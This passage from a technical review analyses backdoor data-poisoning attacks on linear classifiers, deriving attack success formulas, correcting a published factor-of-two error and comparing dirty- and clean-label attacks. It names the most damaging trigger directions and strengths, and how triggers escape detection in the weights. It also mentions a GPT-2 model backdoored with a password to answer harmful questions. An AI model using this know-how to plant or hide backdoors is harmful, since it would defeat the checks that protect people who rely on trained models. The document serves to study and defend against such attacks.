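The score also varies from one input to another. For fixed weights, β̂ᵀx₀ is normal with mean zero and variance ‖β̂‖², because x₀ is a standard normal vector independent of the training set. Granziol and Flynn show that ‖β̂‖² settles at a fixed value, so the triggered score has a normal distribution in the limit. In the notation used here, its variance is

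σ² = h · [κ(1 − ε) + ε(κ + εα²)/(1 + εα²g)²],

where h is the average of s/(s + λ)², or equivalently the rate at which g falls as λ rises.

This step needs a deterministic equivalent for the square of the resolvent. Squaring the resolvent's deterministic equivalent gives the wrong answer. With κ = 0.5 and λ near zero, the clean resolvent behaves like 2I, but its square behaves like 8I instead of 4I. The square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares, and eigenvalues close to zero make the difference large.

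The attack success rate is Φ(M/σ). Without any poison it is 50%, because the score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The rate is normally measured only on inputs from outside the target class, but here that doesn't change it, because the features have the same distribution in both classes.

With λ near zero and κ below 1, the variance can be rearranged into a simpler form:

σ² = (M/α)² + κ(1 − εM)/(1 − κ).

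The first term comes from the variation of test inputs along v. The second comes from noise in the other weights, caused by fitting random labels. The factor 1 − εM is the part of the labels' variance that the regression cannot explain, and it stays close to 1 because only the poison is predictable.

This calculation is short because the labels are independent of the features. In the average of label times features, the clean examples cancel, leaving v as the only systematic direction. If the labels depended on the features, the clean data would add another vector to this average, and the result would depend on that vector's length and its angle to the trigger.

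The formula also doesn't depend on the direction of v, because of a separate assumption that features have the same variance in every direction. It therefore can't be used to test Wang and colleagues' advice to put the trigger where the clean data vary least.

### A factor of two in the 2025 text

The May 2025 text gives a mean of 2εα²/(1 + εα²) for λ near zero, twice the value derived above. For 5% poison and a trigger of strength 4, this is 0.889 instead of 0.444. As the trigger gets stronger, the printed mean approaches 2, but a regression that minimises squared error would not give an average score of 2 to inputs whose label is always 1.

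The error comes from one step in the proof. Granziol and Flynn write the poisoned labels as the original labels plus 2 for each poisoned example, since changing −1 to +1 adds 2. They then drop the contribution of the original labels, arguing that equal numbers of +1 and −1 cancel by symmetry. But the poisoned examples all had the label −1 originally and all moved by αv, so their original labels contribute −εα along the trigger. The added 2s contribute 2εα, so the correct total is εα, half the proof's result.

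The printed variance is correct, but it is inconsistent with the printed mean. At κ = 0.013, the ratio for MNIST, with the same poison and trigger, the variance formula gives the whole weight vector a length of 0.159. The printed mean implies a weight of 0.222 along v alone, but a vector cannot be shorter than one of its components. The corrected weight is 0.111.

The next table shows how the factor affects attack success for 5% poison, α = 4 and λ near zero.

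| Features per example κ | Standard deviation of the score | Attack success, corrected mean | Attack success, printed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 0.16 | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 67% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 2.97 | 56% | 62% |

The correction does not change the paper's qualitative conclusions, because doubling the mean does not affect whether it rises or falls with ε or λ. However, using the formula to predict the attack's success rate will give an overestimate, which is considerable at intermediate values of κ.

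A revision of January 2026 adds an intercept, a constant that the regression fits along with the weights. This changes the answer slightly even when n is much larger than p. Flipping labels makes +1 more common than −1, and the intercept absorbs part of the imbalance. The weight along v becomes

εα(1 − 2ε)/(1 + ε(1 − ε)α²),

which is 0.102 in the example. The trigger then adds 0.409 to the score and the intercept adds 0.080, for a total of 0.489. This version also tends to 1 as α grows.

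### How the attack depends on its parameters

When the poison fraction ε is small, the mean is close to εα²g and the noise hardly changes, so attack success rises linearly from 50%. Granziol and Flynn highlight this linear rise as a non-trivial prediction of the model. The rise slows as ε grows. At κ = 0.5, α = 4 and λ near zero, the corrected formula gives 55% success for 1% poison, 67% for 5%, 79% for 20% and 87% for 50%, when every example originally labelled −1 is poisoned.

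**Trigger strength.** Doubling the trigger's strength raises the mean as much as quadrupling the poison, as in the one-feature example from the first section. The two changes also have nearly the same effect on attack success. With 5% poison, raising α from 4 to 8 increases success from 67% to 78%, while quadrupling the poison instead increases it to 79%.

Strengthening the trigger raises the success rate only up to a limit, because the average score can't exceed 1 and the noise in the other weights remains. At κ = 0.5 with 5% poison, that limit is 85%.

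An attacker can exceed this ceiling by using a stronger trigger at test time than in training, as Peinemann and colleagues' attacker does. The formula assumes equal strengths but is easy to adapt. Training with a trigger of strength 4 and testing with one of strength 8 doubles the average score to 0.889 and leaves the noise unchanged, so attack success rises to 81%, compared with 78% when both strengths are 8. As the training strength α increases, the weight along v grows until α reaches 1/√ε, or about 4.5 here (with λ near zero), and then shrinks because a small weight is enough to fit a very strong trigger. A rise and fall like the one Flynn and colleagues reported therefore appears even with random labels, if the test trigger stays fixed.

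With λ near zero, the number of features per example, κ, has no effect on the average score but a large effect on the noise. The noise term is proportional to κ/(1 − κ), which is 0.013 for MNIST's ratio, 1 at κ = 0.5 and 9 at κ = 0.9. More features per example therefore make the attack less reliable in this model, because the trigger pushes the score just as far but random weights on the other features make it vary more. The formula for λ near zero stops applying at κ = 1, where an unpenalised regression no longer has a unique solution. With a positive λ, the general formula also covers larger values of κ.

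A larger penalty λ reduces both the weight along the trigger and the noise, but it often reduces the noise by more, so it may not work as a defence. The next table uses κ = 0.5, 5% poison and α = 4.

| Penalty λ | Average triggered score | Standard deviation | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.444 | 0.995 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.330 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 85% |
| Very large | Near 0 | Near 0 | 86% |

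The classifier uses only the sign of the score, so shrinking all the scores together protects nobody. With a very large penalty, the weights become proportional to the plain average of label times features. Success then tends to

Φ(εα²/√(κ + ε²α²)).

When the penalty is small, the matrix inverse in the ridge formula magnifies directions in which the sample happens to vary little, and those directions carry mostly noise. A larger penalty limits this magnification.

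Granziol and Flynn found that a larger penalty can help or hurt the attacker, depending on the parameter values. For κ around 0.013 and about 1% poison, they report that it tends to help. The corrected formula also gives a modest gain. With α = 4, the attack's success rate rises from 88% with almost no penalty to 91% with a very large one.

### The trigger in the weights

They also prove that for every fixed direction a, the product β̂ᵀa tends to a constant times vᵀa. The model therefore gives no systematic weight to any fixed direction perpendicular to the trigger. They describe this as the weights aligning with the trigger and use it to look for backdoors.

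The gradient of the loss with respect to an input measures how quickly the loss changes as each feature changes. For linear regression, it is proportional to β̂. The input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is proportional to β̂β̂ᵀ, so its leading eigenvector also points along β̂. If the trigger dominates the weights, a defender can recover the trigger from either the gradient or this eigenvector.

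The direction v is the only systematic one in the weight vector β̂, but it can account for little of the vector's squared length. In the running example with 5% poison, α = 4 and λ near zero, the component along v makes up 49% of the squared length at κ = 0.013 but only 1.2% at κ = 0.5. The rest is noise spread over the other directions.

Whether a defender can still see the trigger in the weights depends on how concentrated it is. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, as in MNIST, and the trigger covers four of them equally. Each trigger pixel then has a systematic weight of 0.056. At κ = 0.013, this is about 14 times the standard deviation of the noise in a single pixel's weight, so the pattern is obvious. At κ = 0.5, it is only 1.6 times the standard deviation, and about 90 ordinary pixels would have bigger weights by chance. A trigger spread thinly over the whole image would be harder to see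 in both cases.

Granziol and Flynn looked for the pattern in real models. They added a 2 × 2 patch to the bottom right of 10% of the nonzero digits in MNIST, labelled those images "0" and trained a softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes. The leading eigenvector of its input Hessian clearly showed the patch. Subtracting the poisoned component from inputs was effective against the backdoor and did little harm to clean predictions.

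The signal was weaker in deep networks. With a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the overlap between the trigger and the leading eigenvector disappeared at poison fractions where the attack still worked well. A defender relying on this eigenvector would miss those backdoors.

In a small experiment, researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to answer harmful questions when a password was present and to refuse otherwise. They then ranked tokens, the pieces of text that the model processes, by the size of their entries in the leading eigenvector. Five of the password's tokens ranked between about 30,000th and 49,000th in the unpoisoned model and between 57th and 97th in the poisoned one. But their entries were still far smaller than those of the top tokens, so a defender who didn't know the password could easily overlook them.

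### Comparison with images

To test the dependence on ε, Granziol and Flynn plotted the theoretical success rate for two trigger strengths beside measured curves from a linear regression on MNIST and a deep network, ResNet-18, on ImageNet. They report strong qualitative agreement, with each curve rising steeply and then levelling off. Doubling the mean preserves this shape, so the comparison can't detect the factor of two. Plotting average scores against the predicted averages would have revealed it.

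MNIST also differs from the model in a way that favours the attacker. The formula assumes that clean inputs have a variance of one along the trigger, but the pixels near the corner of an MNIST image are almost always blank. The clean data therefore barely vary in the trigger's direction, as in the proofs by Manoj and Blum and by Peinemann and colleagues. A high success rate on MNIST may be due more to these blank pixels than to anything in the random-label formula.

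The linear start is the most distinctive prediction, and the CIFAR-10 results don't clearly support it. The table shows the measurements at two learning rates, which set the size of the training steps.

| Poison fraction | Attack success, learning rate 0.01 | Attack success, learning rate 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 77% |
| 0.3% | 71% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 95% |
| 10% | 98% | 99% |

At the lower rate, tripling the poisoned fraction from 0.1% to 0.3% multiplied the success rate by about 30, which looks more like a threshold than a linear relationship. At the higher rate, any initial linear range ended below the smallest fraction tested.

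Label independence is one possible explanation for the mismatch. With random labels, an ordinary input contains no evidence for either class, so the model already assigns half of the inputs to the attacker's target class, and even a very weak trigger changes its prediction for some of the rest. A picture of a horse, however, gives a trained network strong evidence for "horse", and a weak trigger may not overcome that evidence in any picture. The attack's success rate would then stay near zero until the trigger's weight became large enough, and rise quickly afterwards. These results don't isolate the cause, because deep networks differ from ridge regression in many other respects, including having a learning rate.

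Granziol and Flynn also found that reducing weight decay, the usual form of the penalty in network training, made the attack less successful on CIFAR-10 at ordinary learning rates and small poison fractions. This agrees with the model's prediction about λ.

Another experiment on MNIST shows how correctly labelled examples can weaken a dirty-label backdoor. In the ordinary attack on a linear regression, the full four-pixel pattern moved 98% of test images to the target class, and three of its pixels moved about 88%. Random parts of the pattern were then added to other training images, about four times as many as carried the full pattern, without changing their labels. Success with three pixels fell to about 22%, as intended, but success with the full pattern also fell, to 40%. In a linear model each pixel adds its own amount to the score, so the model can't respond to four pixels together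 without also responding to three of them.

### What random labels leave out

On an ordinary input, the score β̂ᵀx₀ is independent of the true label, so clean accuracy is 50% both before and after the attack, regardless of the amount of poison. The model therefore can't be used to test whether a backdoor is stealthy in the usual sense of leaving ordinary predictions intact. On MNIST, where clean accuracy can fall, poisoning reduced the test accuracy of the softmax regression from 88.2% to 87.8%.

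If the model has an intercept, then with 5% poison, α = 4 and far more examples than features, the poisoned model assigns 78% of untriggered inputs to the target class. A defender would notice this imbalance immediately by counting predictions, but not by measuring accuracy, which would still be 50%.

When data are plentiful, the model also exaggerates the attack because no other signal competes with the trigger. Without an intercept, and with n much larger than p, the weights point exactly along v for every positive ε. The model then classifies each input by its component along the trigger, and the attack succeeds with probability Φ(α) however much poison there is. A trigger of strength 2 would work on 98% of inputs with either 10% or 0.001% poison. In a real task, a tiny weight along the trigger would make no difference next to the weights on useful features.

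Random labels can also make the attack look weaker than it is. The noise in the weights is proportional to the part of the labels that the regression can't explain, and it can explain almost none of a random label. If useful features explained most of the labels, the noise would shrink and the trigger's weight would be larger relative to it. The two errors work in opposite directions, so the formula is neither an upper nor a lower bound on attack success in real problems.

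The assumption also removes the distinction between clean-label and dirty-label triggers. The table shows what the learner receives when the attacker poisons 50 of 1,000 training examples.

| Examples in the final training set | Dirty-label attack | Clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|
| With trigger, label +1 | 50 | 50 |
| Without trigger, label +1 | 500 | 450 |
| Without trigger, label −1 | 450 | 500 |

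The 50 triggered examples originally had the label −1 in the dirty-label attack and had +1 all along in the clean-label attack. When labels are independent of features, the examples' features come from the same distribution in both cases, so the two training sets differ only in class balance, and the triggered examples themselves don't show which attack took place.

Even that difference doesn't affect ridge regression without an intercept, because it depends only on the products of labels and features. The poisoned weights therefore have the same distribution in the two attacks, for every n and p. With an intercept, the average triggered score in the example with plentiful data is 0.489 for the dirty-label attack and 0.432 for the clean-label attack, a gap that comes entirely from the class balance.

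This equivalence fails on real photographs, where a pattern pasted onto a recognisable bird has little effect. The disguise that Tsipras and colleagues added makes the poisoned images less informative about their own labels. In that respect they are closer to the random-label model, although the rest of the training set stays informative.

Granziol and Flynn also give a calculation that keeps the relation between features and labels. They treat the trigger as one extra feature t added to a linear regression without a penalty, where t lists its value in each training example. Its weight is

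tᵀe / (tᵀ(I − P)t),

where e contains the residuals, the errors left by the regression without that feature, and P projects onto the other features. On MNIST, the changes in weights predicted in this way matched those from retraining very closely. The formula is an algebraic identity that holds for any dataset, but it needs the actual residuals, so it doesn't predict attack success from ε, α and κ alone.

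Labels affect the trigger's weight through the residuals. A mislabelled example has a larger residual than a correctly labelled one and adds more to the trigger's weight, as in the earlier example with one poisoned point in the plane. If labels are random, the other features don't predict them, and both kinds of example have residuals close to 1.

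## Exact formulas when labels depend on features

Flynn and colleagues derived an exact formula for labels that depend on features, although the algebra is simpler when labels are random. Their data come from the two Gaussian clouds introduced in the first section, with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance C. The attack is the dirty-label backdoor from the previous section, which adds αv to inputs labelled −1 and relabels them +1. Setting μ = 0 makes the two clouds coincide, so the labels are again independent of the features. Also setting C = I gives the model of Granziol and Flynn.

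The learner minimises the average of L(yβᵀx) plus a penalty (λ/2)‖β‖², where L can be any of a range of convex losses. The squared loss L(t) = ½(1 − t)² gives ridge regression. The logistic loss L(t) = log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) gives logistic regression, which is more common for classification.

### From training to a few equations

Because the loss depends only on the product z = yx, the training set consists of two groups, with honest examples centred at μ and poisoned ones at αv − μ. At the minimum of the training objective, the penalty balances the examples:

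λβ̂ = (1/n) Σ −L′(zᵢᵀβ̂) zᵢ.

Each example pulls the weights towards its own z with force −L′. For the squared loss, this force is the residual 1 − zᵀβ̂, so examples the model already fits well exert almost no pull.

In the proportional regime, the sum has a predictable part and a random part. Flynn and colleagues use a theorem that Loureiro and colleagues proved in 2021, under which the trained weights behave like a Gaussian vector that satisfies

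(λI + τC) β̂ = η₁μ + η₂(αv − μ) + noise,

where the noise has covariance (γ/n)C. The numbers η₁ and η₂ are the average forces from the two groups, weighted by the groups' sizes. The average squared force is γ, and τ is the average rate at which the force weakens as an example's score improves. All of these depend on the scores, which depend on the weights. One therefore starts with a guess, computes the scores, updates the numbers and repeats until they stop changing, which takes a few seconds on a computer.

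A fifth number, δ, accounts for each example's influence on its own score. If a model trained without an example would give it a score of s, training with it moves the score to the u that minimises δL(u) + ½(u − s)². For the squared loss with λ near zero and κ below 1, the score moves a fraction κ of the way from s to the ideal value, 1. With two training examples per feature, including an example therefore halves its residual.

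### Formulas for the squared loss

For the squared loss, τ does not depend on the attack and the equations become linear. Define

A = τμᵀ(λI + τC)⁻¹μ and B = τvᵀ(λI + τC)⁻¹v.

When λ is near zero and κ is below 1, A reduces to μᵀC⁻¹μ and B to vᵀC⁻¹v. The best possible clean accuracy is then Φ(√A), so A measures how much the features reveal about the labels. If v is one of the principal axes of the clean data, B is one divided by the variance along v.

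Suppose also that the trigger doesn't overlap with the class difference, so that vᵀ(λI + τC)⁻¹μ = 0. The average weights then satisfy

vᵀβ̂ = εαB(1 + 2(1 − ε)A)/D,

μᵀβ̂ = A(1 − 2ε + ε(1 − ε)α²B)/D,

with D = 1 + A + εα²B(1 + (1 − ε)A).

Flynn and colleagues call vᵀβ̂ the trigger alignment and μᵀβ̂ the benign alignment. The trigger alignment is the amount by which a trigger of strength 1 raises the score. The benign alignment is the average score of a clean input in favour of its own class. If the attacker uses a trigger of strength α_test at test time and the scores have variance σ² = β̂ᵀCβ̂, then

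attack success = Φ((α_test vᵀβ̂ − μᵀβ̂)/σ) and clean accuracy = Φ(μᵀβ̂/σ).

When labels are independent of features, A is zero and the trigger alignment is εαB/(1 + εα²B). This agrees with the corrected formula in the previous section and its average triggered score of 0.444.

### The same attack on random and informative labels

Flynn and colleagues analyse only dirty-label attacks and don't make the comparison that follows. Its numbers come from solving their squared-loss equations for one case, with the centre of the poisoned group changed to αv + μ for the clean-label attack.

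In this example, 5% of the training set is poisoned, and the trigger has strength 4 in both training and testing. The covariance is the identity, there are far more examples than features, λ is near zero and the model has no intercept. The weight along the class difference is a, and the weight along the trigger is b.

If μ = 0, there is no class difference and both attacks give the single equation 1.8b = 0.2, so b = 0.111. No other direction has any weight. The attack succeeds with probability Φ(4), which is over 99.9%, compared with 50% for an unpoisoned model.

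Now let μ have length 2 and be perpendicular to v. An unpoisoned model has a clean accuracy of 97.7% and assigns only 2.3% of inputs from the −1 class to the target class, with or without the trigger. The dirty-label attack gives

5a − 0.4b = 1.8

−0.4a + 1.8b = 0.2

and the clean-label attack gives

5a + 0.4b = 2

0.4a + 1.8b = 0.2.

The coefficients on the left are averages over the training set. The mean square of z is 1 + 2² = 5 along the class difference and 1 + εα² = 1.8 along the trigger. The mean product of the two components is −2εα = −0.4 for the dirty-label attack and 2εα = 0.4 for the clean-label attack. The right-hand sides are the averages of z in the two directions.

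| Case | a | b | Score added by the trigger (4b) | Score to overcome (2a) | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, either attack | – | 0.111 | 0.44 | 0 | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| Informative labels, no attack | 0.400 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Informative labels, dirty-label attack | 0.376 | 0.195 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 53% | 96.2% |
| Informative labels, clean-label attack | 0.398 | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 3.8% | 97.7% |

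When labels depend on features, the trigger's weight in the dirty-label attack rises from 0.111 to 0.195, because a mislabelled example contradicts what the model has learned and leaves a large residual. But every triggered input now also contains evidence for its true class, which the trigger has to outweigh. The second effect is larger here, so the attack's success rate falls from nearly 100% to about 50%.

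The clean-label attack is weaker in both respects. The unpoisoned model already gives examples of the target class an average score of 0.8, which leaves a residual of only 0.2 for the trigger to explain, compared with 1.8 for mislabelled examples. In general, the dirty-label attack gives the trigger 1 + 2(1 − ε)A times as much weight as the clean-label attack. This factor rises from 1 when A is zero to 8.6 here, so the attacker gains more from falsifying labels when they are more predictable.

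A clean-label attacker can compensate by using a much stronger trigger at test time. Success reaches 50% at a test strength of about 35, compared with 3.9 for the dirty-label attack. Strengthening the trigger equally in training and testing doesn't help the clean-label attacker much. As this shared strength grows without limit, the clean-label attack approaches only 7% success, compared with 99.4% for the dirty-label attack.

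Disguising the poisoned examples helps the attacker more. If the attacker moves the features of each correctly labelled poisoned example halfway to the other class along the class difference, while a person still sees the original class, the success rate rises from 3.8% to 20%. If the features move all the way to the other class, the poisoned z is centred at αv − μ, as in the dirty-label attack, and the success rate is again 53%. This is a linear version of the disguise that Turner, Tsipras and Mądry used on their poisoned images of birds.

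*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* provides an independent check on the dirty-label figure. The paper also derives exact formulas for two Gaussian clouds, but its linear model has an intercept. Solving its equations for the case above gives 56% success instead of 53%, and its simpler formula for very rare poison gives 50%.

### Training with a stronger trigger

In practice the trigger at test time may have to be modest, for instance a sticker on a road sign, while the attacker can choose any strength for the training examples. Flynn and colleagues therefore fix α_test and vary α. The trigger alignment has α in its numerator and α² in its denominator, so it rises, peaks and falls. The peak is at

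α² = (1 + A)/(εB(1 + (1 − ε)A)).

A weak training trigger is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the data, so the model learns little about it. When the training trigger is very strong, the model can fit the poisoned examples with only a small weight on it, so a test trigger of ordinary strength has little effect.

For the logistic loss, the score of a poisoned example can keep growing, but only about as fast as log α, so the trigger alignment shrinks at least as fast as log α/α, up to a constant. Flynn and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of convex losses, the alignment has a maximum at some finite strength. For the squared loss, they also prove that this is the only peak.

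They also found that clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger. The mislabelled examples have features typical of the −1 class, so they contradict the rule for telling the classes apart. With a strong trigger, the model can use the trigger to fit these examples without weakening that rule. For the squared loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that the benign alignment always increases with α, up to an error that vanishes in large datasets.

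A higher benign alignment does not always mean higher accuracy, because multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. The link depends on the variance of the scores. When the class difference and the trigger lie along main axes of the data, the variance is

σ² = (μᵀβ̂)²/μᵀC⁻¹μ + (vᵀβ̂)²/vᵀC⁻¹v + ζ.

The last term, ζ, is the noise floor. It comes from random weights on all the other features and is proportional to κ. If this noise is the main source of error, a larger benign alignment raises accuracy by increasing the useful signal relative to the noise. With plentiful data, ζ vanishes and the trigger's own contribution to the variance can matter more. The next table applies the formulas to the dirty-label case above, with μ of length 2 and a test trigger of strength 4.

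| Training strength α | Clean accuracy, plentiful data | Clean accuracy, κ = 0.5 | Attack success, plentiful data | Attack success, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 85.0% | 2.3% | 15% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 85.4% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 | 96.2% | 86.5% | 53% | 52% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 89.2% | 33% | 38% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 90.3% | 13% | 23% |

With two examples per feature, clean accuracy rises steadily as the training trigger gets stronger. With plentiful data, it first falls, because the weight on the trigger adds variation unrelated to the class, and then recovers once the training strength passes about 4.4. The claim that stronger training triggers improve clean accuracy therefore requires a noise floor that outweighs the trigger's contribution. Flynn and colleagues leave this contribution out of their argument because it was tiny in their image data.

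For losses other than the squared loss, the proofs establish less about how benign alignment changes with α. With plentiful data, the weights return to their unpoisoned values as α grows without limit. If the class difference lies along a main axis of the data, benign alignment is lower at α = 0 than in that limit. These results don't prove that the alignment rises steadily in between.

The peak in attack success appears only when the training and test strengths can differ. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* uses the same strength for both, and in its formula, success rises towards an upper limit and never falls.

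### The most damaging direction

For a fixed α, the trigger alignment depends on the direction v only through B, and it increases with B. B is largest when v is the eigenvector of C with the smallest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which the clean data vary least. Wang and colleagues had recommended the same direction based on bounds on the error, but the exact formula shows that it maximises the learned response to the trigger.

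The advantage comes from the covariance and does not require informative labels. The table varies only the variance of the clean data along the trigger. The other settings are the same as in the case above, with plentiful data and a trigger of strength 4 in both training and testing.

| Variance along the trigger | Random labels, either attack | Informative labels, dirty-label attack | Informative labels, clean-label attack |
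|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Over 99.9% | 91% | 5.5% |
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 53% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 13% | 2.8% |

Every attack in the table does better when the variance is lower, whether labels are random or informative. Granziol and Flynn's formula can't show this because it assumes equal variances. In the table, clean-label and dirty-label attacks differ only when labels are informative, and they do so whatever the covariance is. The attacker's choice of direction also matters much more when labels are informative, because with random labels the trigger has no other evidence to overcome.

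A formula in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* agrees with this result. In the paper's linear model, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate is inversely proportional to √B, so a low-variance direction needs a weaker trigger. The accompanying text says instead that a high-variance direction is easier for the attacker, which contradicts the paper's own definitions.

Both the formula for the peak and the advice on direction assume that the trigger v is nearly orthogonal to the class difference μ. Flynn and colleagues require vᵀCᵏμ to approach zero for k = 0, 1, 2, …, so that v and μ stay nearly orthogonal even after the matrix inverse in the formulas mixes the features. A random direction satisfies this in high dimensions. With 3,072 features, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and μ is typically about 0.02. They argue that a small patch in the corner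 of an image also has little to do with the difference between classes.

Without this restriction, the lowest-variance direction need not be the most damaging. In the case above, an attacker could add a vector of length 4 that points from the −1 class to the +1 class. This would move the centre of the −1 cloud onto the centre of the +1 cloud, and the model would give 97.7% of the altered inputs the target label without any poisoning. That is an evasion attack, since it exploits what a model learns from clean data. If a trigger of the same length has a cosine of 0.2 with the class difference, the unpoisoned model assigns 11.5% of triggered inputs to the target class, compared with 2.3% without the trigger. Part of a measured success rate may therefore not be due to the poison, which an experimenter can check by applying the trigger to inputs of a clean model.

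### Tests on photographs

Flynn and colleagues tested the theory on the aeroplanes and automobiles in CIFAR-10, with about 9,600 training images and 3,072 features per image, so κ was about 0.32. They poisoned 5% of the data by brightening a 2 × 2 pixel square in the top-left corner of aeroplane images and relabelling those images as automobiles. The training strength ranged from 0 to 1.5, and the test strength was 0.5. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a strength of 0.5 raises each of the square's 12 colour values by about 0.14, so the trigger was fairly faint.

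Logistic regression was trained on the real photographs and on artificial data drawn from two Gaussian clouds with the same means and covariance, and both sets of results were compared with the numerical solution of the equations. Clean accuracy rose with the training strength, while attack success and the trigger alignment rose to a peak and then fell. The results on artificial data were close to the theory, and the results on photographs were close to those on artificial data. Photographs are far from Gaussian, so this agreement suggests that a linear classifier responds mostly to the means and covariance of the images.

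They also used the fitted equations to break down the variance of the scores:

| Source of variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Difference between the classes | 79.9% |
| Noise floor | 19.7% |
| Trigger | 0.5% |
| Overlap between trigger and class difference | −0.05% |

The small overlap supports the assumption that this trigger is nearly orthogonal to the class difference. The trigger's share is far below that of the noise, which explains why clean accuracy rose here but falls at first in the example with plentiful data. The paper gives the poison fraction for these figures as 5% in one place and 10% in another.

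They repeated the experiment with ResNet-18, averaging over 25 training runs at each setting. Again, clean accuracy rose with the training strength, and attack success peaked at a finite strength. They also tested 20 eigenvectors of the image covariance as triggers, all with a strength of 0.5, and the attack worked best along those with low variance. The equations don't cover deep networks, so these experiments support the three patterns but not the theory's numerical predictions. All the image tests used one pair of classes and an attacker who changed labels.

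### Which conclusions from random labels still hold

The peak's position hardly depends on the labels. With 5% poison and identity covariance, the trigger alignment is highest at a training strength of 4.47 when labels are random and at 4.56 when the class mean has length 2. Even with perfectly predictable labels, the peak would be at only 4.59. The clean-label attack has the same denominator D, so its alignment peaks at the same strength, although the peak is much lower. With random labels and plentiful data, however, only the alignment peaks. The attack succeeds with probability Φ(α_test) at every training strength, because no other feature predicts the label.

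The trigger's weight still grows with the poison fraction, except that when labels are informative and the training trigger is extremely strong, adding more poison can lower the trigger alignment. This never happens with random labels. In the case above, it begins at a training strength of about 64 for 5% poison and about 13 for 20% poison.

The relationship between poison and attack success changes much more. With random labels and plentiful data, any positive amount of poison gives the same success rate. With a class mean of length 2 and a trigger of strength 4 in training and testing, the dirty-label attack depends strongly on the amount:

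| Poison fraction ε | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 20% | 90% |

The curve initially rises at about 4 percentage points for each 1% of poison, then steepens to about 11 points for each 1% and finally levels off. Under random labels, the rise in the proportional regime is steepest at the start. A slow start followed by a rapid rise is closer to the threshold-like curve that Granziol and Flynn measured on CIFAR-10 at the lower learning rate, although their curve was much steeper.

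When labels are random, the noise from having few examples per feature always makes the attack less reliable. When labels are informative, this noise pushes every success rate towards 50%, so it helps an attack that usually fails and harms one that usually succeeds. In the table of training strengths, the attack with a training strength of 20 succeeds 13% of the time with plentiful data and 23% at κ = 0.5. Informative labels also reduce the noise. For a training strength of 4, κ = 0.5 and λ near zero, the variance from the noise floor is 0.29, compared with 0.98 when labels are random.

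Increasing the penalty λ can raise or lower attack success. In the random-label example with κ = 0.5, a very large penalty raised it from 67% to 86%. In the informative case with plentiful data, success falls from 53% with almost no penalty to 32% at λ = 1, 10% at λ = 10 and 6% with a very large penalty, while clean accuracy rises slightly. Without a penalty, the regression divides the average signal along the class difference by about 5 and the signal along the trigger by only 1.8. This favours the trigger, and a large penalty removes that advantage.

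This result depends on the covariance as well as the labels. Suppose the variance of the clean data along the class difference falls to 0.01, and the length of the class mean falls from 2 to 0.2. The labels are exactly as predictable as before, and with λ near zero the attack again succeeds 53% of the time. But a penalty of λ = 1 now suppresses the useful direction far more than the trigger, so attack success rises to over 99.9% and clean accuracy falls from 96% to 68%. A defender therefore can't tell from the label assumption or the poison fraction alone whether a larger penalty is safer. On CIFAR-10, Granziol and Flynn found that less weight decay made the attack less successful. Their finding fits the second covariance better, though a deep network differs from ridge regression in many other ways.

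The trigger is also harder to find in the weights when labels depend on features. With random labels, the trigger is the only systematic direction in the weights. In the informative case with identity covariance, the weights combine the trigger with the class difference. The trigger accounts for 21% of their squared length after the dirty-label attack and 0.3% after the clean-label attack. A defender who inspects the gradient or the leading eigenvector of the input Hessian would mostly see the legitimate class difference.

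### A learner that can detect the trigger separately

A linear model has to treat the trigger as one more contribution to the score. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* adds a single nonlinear feature and still obtains exact formulas. Its model gives an input the score

βᵀx + ½q(uᵀx)² + c,

where u is a direction, q is the curvature and c is an intercept. Without poison, the best value of q is zero, because the two clouds are mirror images and a squared feature can't tell them apart. The poison makes q non-zero, with a sign that favours the target class. The model then has a detector that responds to unusually large values along u. This detector works best when u equals C⁻¹v up to scale.

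The difference appears in how much poison the attack needs. A linear model learns a weight proportional to εα when poison is rare, and the test trigger multiplies this by α, so the total effect is proportional to εα². The curvature is proportional to εα², and the squared test trigger multiplies it by α² again, giving εα⁴. In the limit of rare poison and strong triggers, for a trigger orthogonal to the class difference, the success rates are

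linear model: Φ(−√A + ((1 + 2A)/√A) · εα²B/(1 + εα²B)),

with the nonlinear feature: Φ(−√A + ((1 + 2A)/√A) · εα⁴B²/(2 + εα⁴B²)).

For A = 4 and B = 1, an attack with 5% poison needs a trigger of strength 7.3 to succeed 90% of the time against the linear model, and 3.2 against the nonlinear one. With 0.05% poison, the required strengths are 73 and 10. Both models have the same upper limit on attack success because neither removes the variation in the evidence for an input's true class. When the poison fraction is small, the drop in clean accuracy is proportional to the square of that fraction in both models.

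In a test with parameters from the digits 3 and 8 in MNIST, poisoning 1% of one class with a trigger of strength 1 succeeded 97% of the time with the nonlinear feature and 15% without it. The training points came from Gaussian clouds fitted to the images, so the test checks the formulas but not the Gaussian assumption. The experimenters also trained neural networks on several datasets in two ways, one that kept the internal features nearly fixed and one that let them change. At every poison fraction tested, attacks on the networks whose features could change worked with weaker triggers.

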